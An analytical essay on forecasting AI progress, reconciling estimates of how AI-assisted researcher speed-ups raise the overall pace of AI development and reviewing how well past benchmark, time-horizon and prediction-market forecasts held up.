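Anthropic estimated in April that a fourfold gain in staff productivity had less than doubled the overall pace of progress. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace requires researchers to work roughly ten times as fast. Most of the apparent difference between the two estimates disappears when we follow the steps behind them.

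Cotra measures capability by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. If total growth doubles while computing power keeps growing at the old rate, all of the extra growth must come from better methods. Efficiency would then have to grow three times as fast as before if methods originally supplied half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

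Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double the rate at which they discover better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which changes the exponents in Greenblatt's formula to 0.5 each. If computing power for experiments keeps growing as before, the rate of discovery is multiplied by the square root of the speed-up in labour. Researchers would have to work 4 times as fast to double the rate and 9 times as fast to triple it.

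| Researchers work faster by | Methods improve faster by | Overall pace if methods supplied half of growth | Overall pace if methods supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

Anthropic's April estimate fits the second row. A fourfold gain in productivity raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, which is less than double. Anthropic and Cotra therefore largely agree on how gains in productivity translate into overall pace.

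Cotra's last step, which the table leaves out, raises the requirement from 4–9 times to about 10 times. When research speeds up, people use up the easier ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. Hiring used to make up for this, but the number of human researchers is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to provide increasing help to hold the new pace. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

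A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days of work in one day. This is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because larger teams spend more time coordinating and some steps have to wait for others.

The figure also depends heavily on Cotra's assumption about computing power. If Anthropic tripled its computing power for experiments relative to the earlier trend, researchers would need to work only 3 times as fast, not 9, to triple the rate of discovery. If Tadepalli is right that this computing power grew with AI's help, a researcher speed-up of less than tenfold would be enough to explain the data.

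Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses the doubling as evidence about future progress. If researchers became much faster and progress doubled, computing power can't have been as tight a bottleneck as some economists expected, though it could still become one later. But this inference holds only if labour caused most of the doubling. If computing power for experiments also grew, we have not yet seen how far faster researchers could get without that growth.

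### Merged code, surveys and polls

All these calculations depend on how much faster researchers now work, and the available measurements of that are poor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, has used a basic model to convert the figure into an overall speed-up for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, the model gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

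Kwa's estimate of the overall speed-up stays between 2.75 and 2.91 times whether coding is easier or harder to substitute for other work. If more code is of little use without more thinking, researchers should spend less time coding, and they could produce 8 times as much code only if AI made them about 23 times as fast at it. If code can replace much of the other work, they should spend more time coding, and being about 5 times as fast would be enough.

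The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range reduces the increase in code from 8 times to about 4.4 times, and the overall speed-up comes to about 2 times. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for monitoring a long experiment. After allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is a speed-up of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone.

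According to the table, a speed-up of 2.5 to 2.8 times would make overall progress at most 1.5 times as fast, which is below METR's estimate of about two times. Part of the gap may come from AI helping with work other than coding, from growth in AI use since the second quarter, or from other causes of the acceleration.

OpenAI's figures suggest that a rise in code output is weak evidence of faster research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that code per contributor at OpenAI also rose about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher almost stopped growing. If computing power is the limit, faster coding won't lead to many more experiments, although researchers may be choosing or designing them better. At Anthropic, by contrast, one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas.

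Staff estimates of their own productivity are even higher. Anthropic employees answered informal Slack polls in October with emoji reactions, and their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this is close to the tenfold speed-up in the calculation. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement shouldn't count for much because both numbers are so uncertain.

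People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment with open-source developers, participants thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The tools are much better now, so people may no longer overestimate their help, but the result shows how wrong such impressions can be.

Anthropic's more formal surveys have weaknesses too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and criticised the staff survey for its framing, small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it did not think the survey showed this.

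The self-reports are also hard to reconcile with the AECI trend. Between March and October 2026, staff's typical estimate of their productivity gain rose from 4 times to 12 times. In the table, that would raise the overall pace from about 1.5 times the old rate to more than 2.2 times, so the trend should have steepened during the year. But METR fits a single straight line to the whole period. Harder problems may have offset the gain, the scores may be too noisy to show a curve, or staff may have felt three times as productive as in March without being so. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

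## How well forecasts from past scores have done

Forecasters can only work from past scores to predict whether Anthropic's models will keep improving at their new pace. Enough earlier forecasts have now come due to check how well this works. Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead have mostly been fairly accurate. Some of the large errors came from faulty tests, and others from relying on an old rate of progress. Forecasts of what AI would do outside benchmarks have been less accurate.

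### What each kind of forecast needs

To predict the next score on a single benchmark, a forecaster needs recent scores from the middle of the benchmark's range, where scores still change with ability. The forecaster also needs to know the highest score a model can legitimately reach, which depends on how many problems are faulty.

A combined index such as the ECI has no fixed ceiling, because Epoch AI can add harder tests. To predict its next value, a forecaster needs past values on a stable scale and an assumption about the shape of the trend.

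Predicting when AI will be able to do something in the real world, such as a programmer's job, requires both the trend in scores and the score at which that ability will appear. Past scores can provide only the trend, since no model has reached that score yet.

### Testing a forecast on the past

A backtest makes a forecast using only the data available at a past date and compares it with what happened next. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability index from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month.

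The forecast may have missed by more than "slightly." The index rose by about 0.35 units a year before 2024. At that rate, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.81, the frontier would have reached about 2.2 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. The gap equals nearly ten months of progress at the paper's average rate, although the backtest's line may have been steeper than this rough estimate, which would make the miss smaller.

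The paper also made a real forecast in late 2025, that the frontier would keep rising by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the current ECI scale. Adding that rate to GPT-5's score of 150 gives about 164 for early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 then, so the forecast was again a little low but within its interval. Using only the faster rate since 2024 would have given about 168.

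Ho and colleagues also tested how soon their method would detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. They simulated models and benchmarks, fitted two joined lines to the results and counted an acceleration when the second line was steep enough relative to the first. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, detection took two to three months. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

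The method gave false alarms in 14 to 54 percent of simulations without any acceleration, depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose one period in ten contains a real acceleration and the method always catches it. At the paper's average false alarm rate of 38 percent, only about 23 percent of alarms would be real (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38)). The method can also miss real changes. On the historical data, it estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just below the paper's threshold of 2.

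### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, asking them to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions for 2025 with the results.

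The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80 percent intervals contained the result. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
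| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly as many as should. But the nearly 700 intervals covered only five outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence of good judgement than if each had covered a separate outcome. The OSWorld share probably uses an earlier result of 66.3 percent.

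The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the log-odds rose almost twice as much as the median forecaster expected. Some respondents had thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on it so as not to attract attention.

The FrontierMath forecast looks excellent, but it was partly lucky. The median forecaster probably underestimated the models and overestimated how many of the problems were sound, and the two errors cancelled out. Only 57 percent of the problems in the lower three tiers were sound. If the best model scored all its points on those, it solved about 71 percent of them. One forecaster, writing for Epoch AI, had thought a score of 75 percent reasonable and later counted this as a mistake, but it was close as an estimate of what models could do on sound problems.

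Faulty problems may also explain why the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. The post's author found the result puzzling, but wrote before OpenAI's audit. Because 16 percent of the problems were faulty, a score of 88 percent would have been very hard to reach in 2025.

The survey also shows how forecasters reacted to a jump, because OpenAI announced o3 and its FrontierMath score of about 25 percent while the survey was open. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards. Respondents overreacted slightly, but the jump made their forecasts more accurate. Part of the overshoot may have arisen because OpenAI supplied the starting score and Epoch AI, whose scores were often lower, supplied the final one.

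### Forecasts for 2026

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) announced a second survey, which closed on 25 January. Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, has markets on some of the same questions.

In late March, traders on the Manifold question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* thought 170 to 175 was the most likely range, with a probability of 29 percent. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted 169 in January on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Epoch AI's trend line since o1-mini gives about 169.5 for the end of December. The question is still open, but GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, so these forecasts will probably not be far off.

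Forecasts of METR's time horizon have been too low. Cotra predicted that the best 50 percent horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes that forecast as clearly too conservative by early March.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a similar miss. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Almost all the growth that experts had expected by December came within three weeks.

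The experts' median forecast implies that horizons would double about every seven months, which matches the average since 2019. If they had assumed the faster recent pace, a doubling every 3.5 months, the forecast would have been about 8 hours. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, so part of the rise had already happened but had not yet been measured.

### The market on FrontierMath Tier 4

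The clearest miss is in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market on the best result by the end of 2026. On 9 May, the market put the chance of a score of 90 percent or more at 4 percent, and the most likely range for the score was 60 to 70 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent in September, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model.

Under the market's rules, an updated set of problems counts if its difficulty is comparable. Two days after the snapshot, Epoch AI announced that its review had flagged widespread errors, and the corrected version came out in June.

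Models could score at most about 60 percent on the old version unless they gained points on faulty problems, so a score of 90 was practically impossible. Traders in the market gave a 73 percent chance to scores of 60 or more, so they had not allowed for the faults. Their 4 percent reflected how fast they expected models to improve.

The correction made part of that improvement unnecessary. May's record of 40 percent on the old version corresponds to about 66 percent on the sound problems. Going from 40 to 90 percent is a rise of 2.6 in log-odds, and the correction accounts for about 1.1 of that, or two fifths. It accounts for about a quarter of the rise from 40 percent to GPT-6 Astra's 98. Better models account for most of the rest, so traders would probably still have been too cautious if they had known about the errors.

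This is one Manifold market with 33 traders, and events with a probability of 4 percent do sometimes happen. But the traders had come no closer to the right answer since February, when they also put the chance of 90 or more at 4 percent. That was before GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record from 31 to 40 percent.

By 16 June, another market, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*, put the probability of a Tier 4 score of 80 or more at 98.9 percent. This is little evidence of forecasting skill, because Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the corrected problems that month.

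The 2025 market missed in the opposite direction. At one point, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* put the chance of a score of 50 or more at 59 percent, but the result was 40.7. Faulty problems held scores down in 2025, and correcting them raised scores in 2026, so a trader who judged the models' abilities correctly could still have lost money in both years.

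Forecasting sites handle such changes differently. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 question in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*. That may be the fairest treatment of the forecasters, but an annulled question can't count as a miss, so the remaining record may make the forecasts look better than they were.

### Different curves through the same data

Forecasts over several years also depend on the shape of the trend. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on LessWrong, reanalyses METR's time-horizon data with item response theory, allowing tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty. It then tries four curves for how ability grows over time.

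In the linear version, ability rises steadily, so time horizons double about every 4.3 months. In the quadratic version, the doublings get faster. The power law can bend either way, but the fitted curve also accelerates, and the saturating curve levels off. The post scores each curve on how well it predicts results left out of the fit, and the four are nearly tied.

The table shows when each curve predicts a 50 percent horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95 percent intervals.

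| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Suppose one trend doubles every 4.3 months, and another starts at the same pace but each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the one before. After three doublings, the second trend is less than three weeks ahead, a gap that noisy data would easily hide. After 16 doublings, it is more than 20 months ahead.

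The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals in the table, because the post treats the human completion times as exact. The post also fits a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data had almost no effect on the estimate of that date.

A METR researcher replied that the organisation has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the post's author refitted the curves to all the data, the curves still had similar scores. In Epoch AI's cross-validation, which tested curves on later models, several accelerating curves also scored close to the best.

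Results since then have been ahead of the linear version. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025, and doubling every 4.3 months from there would give about 22 hours at the end of August 2026. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, on its new task set, is about a working week, roughly twice as long. This favours the accelerating curves somewhat, but the difference is small compared with METR's margins of error, and the change of tasks could account for part of it.

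### Putting a date on a real-world ability

The 125-year horizon in the table is one guess at the threshold for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. The forecast depends as much on this guess as on the curve. If the right threshold were one month, the linear forecast would be almost four years earlier.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from a group that forecasts this milestone, sets the threshold in several ways. One is by coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes programmers. The group finds it much easier to say how much uplift an automated coder would provide than what time horizon it would have. But uplift is hard to measure, as the wide range of estimates at Anthropic shows.

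A forecaster who misjudges how benchmark results translate into other work can also be off by many months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as METR's, but they now seem to be about 20 times as long. A fivefold error is 2.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace.

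Epoch AI found that the 2025 survey's forecasts were less accurate for outcomes outside benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of respondents' 80 percent intervals contained the actual figure. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the miss, because tripling the right starting figure would still have produced a forecast of about $19 billion.

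Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did. They had followed AI closely and predicted its scores well, but they overestimated some of its effects and underestimated others.

The most ambitious predictions have hardly any track record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, notes that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes that could be used for calibration. It also reports that researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys held a year apart.

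### New questions for an old model

Old test results can also be a poor guide to an existing model's score on newer questions. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 datasets whose questions carry dates, such as patents and medical papers. They predicted each model's score on the next year's questions from its scores on earlier ones. The average error was about a third lower when they used only the latest year's score than when they averaged the scores from all earlier years.

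For example, suppose a model scores 80, 76, 72 and 68 percent on questions from four successive years, and 64 percent on the next year's. As a forecast of that last score, the average of the first four, 74, is 10 points too high, while the fourth score alone is only 4 points too high.

This experiment keeps the model the same and changes the questions, so its result is useful to a company choosing an existing model for next year's documents. Forecasting a score jump means predicting how better models will do on the same questions. The experiment doesn't show that the latest rise between models is the best guide to the next rise.

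### What usually follows the largest jump

Measurement error alone can make a large jump look like the start of a slowdown. In this made-up example, true ability rises by 3 points with every release, but two of the scores contain errors.

| Release | True ability | Error | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 | 150 | |
| 2 | 153 | −1 | 152 | +2 |
| 3 | 156 | +2 | 158 | +6 |
| 4 | 159 | 0 | 159 | +1 |
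| 5 | 162 | 0 | 162 | +3 |

The third release appears to be a breakthrough and the fourth a disappointment because the lucky error of 2 points adds to the third release's gain and is missing from the fourth's. An extreme measurement is usually partly luck, and the luck seldom repeats, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

If the true gain were always 3 points, the extra 3 points in a gain of 6 would come entirely from errors in the scores. On average, half of the extra would come from a low score before the jump and half from a high score after it, so the expected next gain would be 3 − 1.5, or 1.5 points.

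Real gains do vary. If they have a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, two thirds of the excess is real on average. The best estimate of the true gain is then 5 points, and the expected next gain is 2.5, only slightly below normal.

Even without any error, a record gain is hard to repeat. If the latest of ten gains is the largest so far, the pattern expected from independent gains with the same distribution is that the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of beating it. A smaller rise after a jump is therefore weak evidence that progress has slowed or that the jump was a fluke.

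For the same reason, a single high score should not change a long-run forecast much. Todd made this point about Claude Mythos Preview in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* in May 2026. Suppose 12 evenly spaced releases lie on a line that rises 2 points per release, and the next release scores 5 points above that line. Refitting the line raises its slope only to about 2.2 and the forecast for the following release by about 1.5 points. This small change is right if the high score is an outlier. But if later scores also stay 5 points above the old line, the forecast should have risen by the full 5 points, and it will be too low for several releases.

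Todd also listed in advance what would suggest a real acceleration. One sign was an 80 percent horizon of around 6 hours for Mythos Preview, but METR measured 3.1 hours. Another was that the next one or two big releases would score above the ECI trend. Claude Fable 5 was less than a point above it in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol was almost 2 points below it in July. These results were evidence against an acceleration across the industry, although METR later found an acceleration at Anthropic.

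None of the studies discussed here tested whether unusually small gains tend to follow unusually large ones between successive AI models. The record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the record rose 12 times, by 2.2 points on average. The two largest rises, 6.0 points for o1 and 3.2 for GPT-5.5 Pro, were followed by rises of 2.0 and 0.8 points.

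The next rise averaged 1.4 points after the six above-average rises and 2.2 points after the below-average ones. But two of those six came just before OpenAI released a Pro version of the same model, and a Pro version would normally add little. Without these two, the average is 2.0 points, close to the overall average. The list also includes only models that set records, so it can't show scores falling.

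A better test would be to run every model twice on the same benchmarks, using the first scores to pick out the large jumps and the second to measure them. Luck in the first run would not carry over to the second, so any part of a jump that disappeared would be noise. Researchers could then check whether smaller gains followed the ones that remained.
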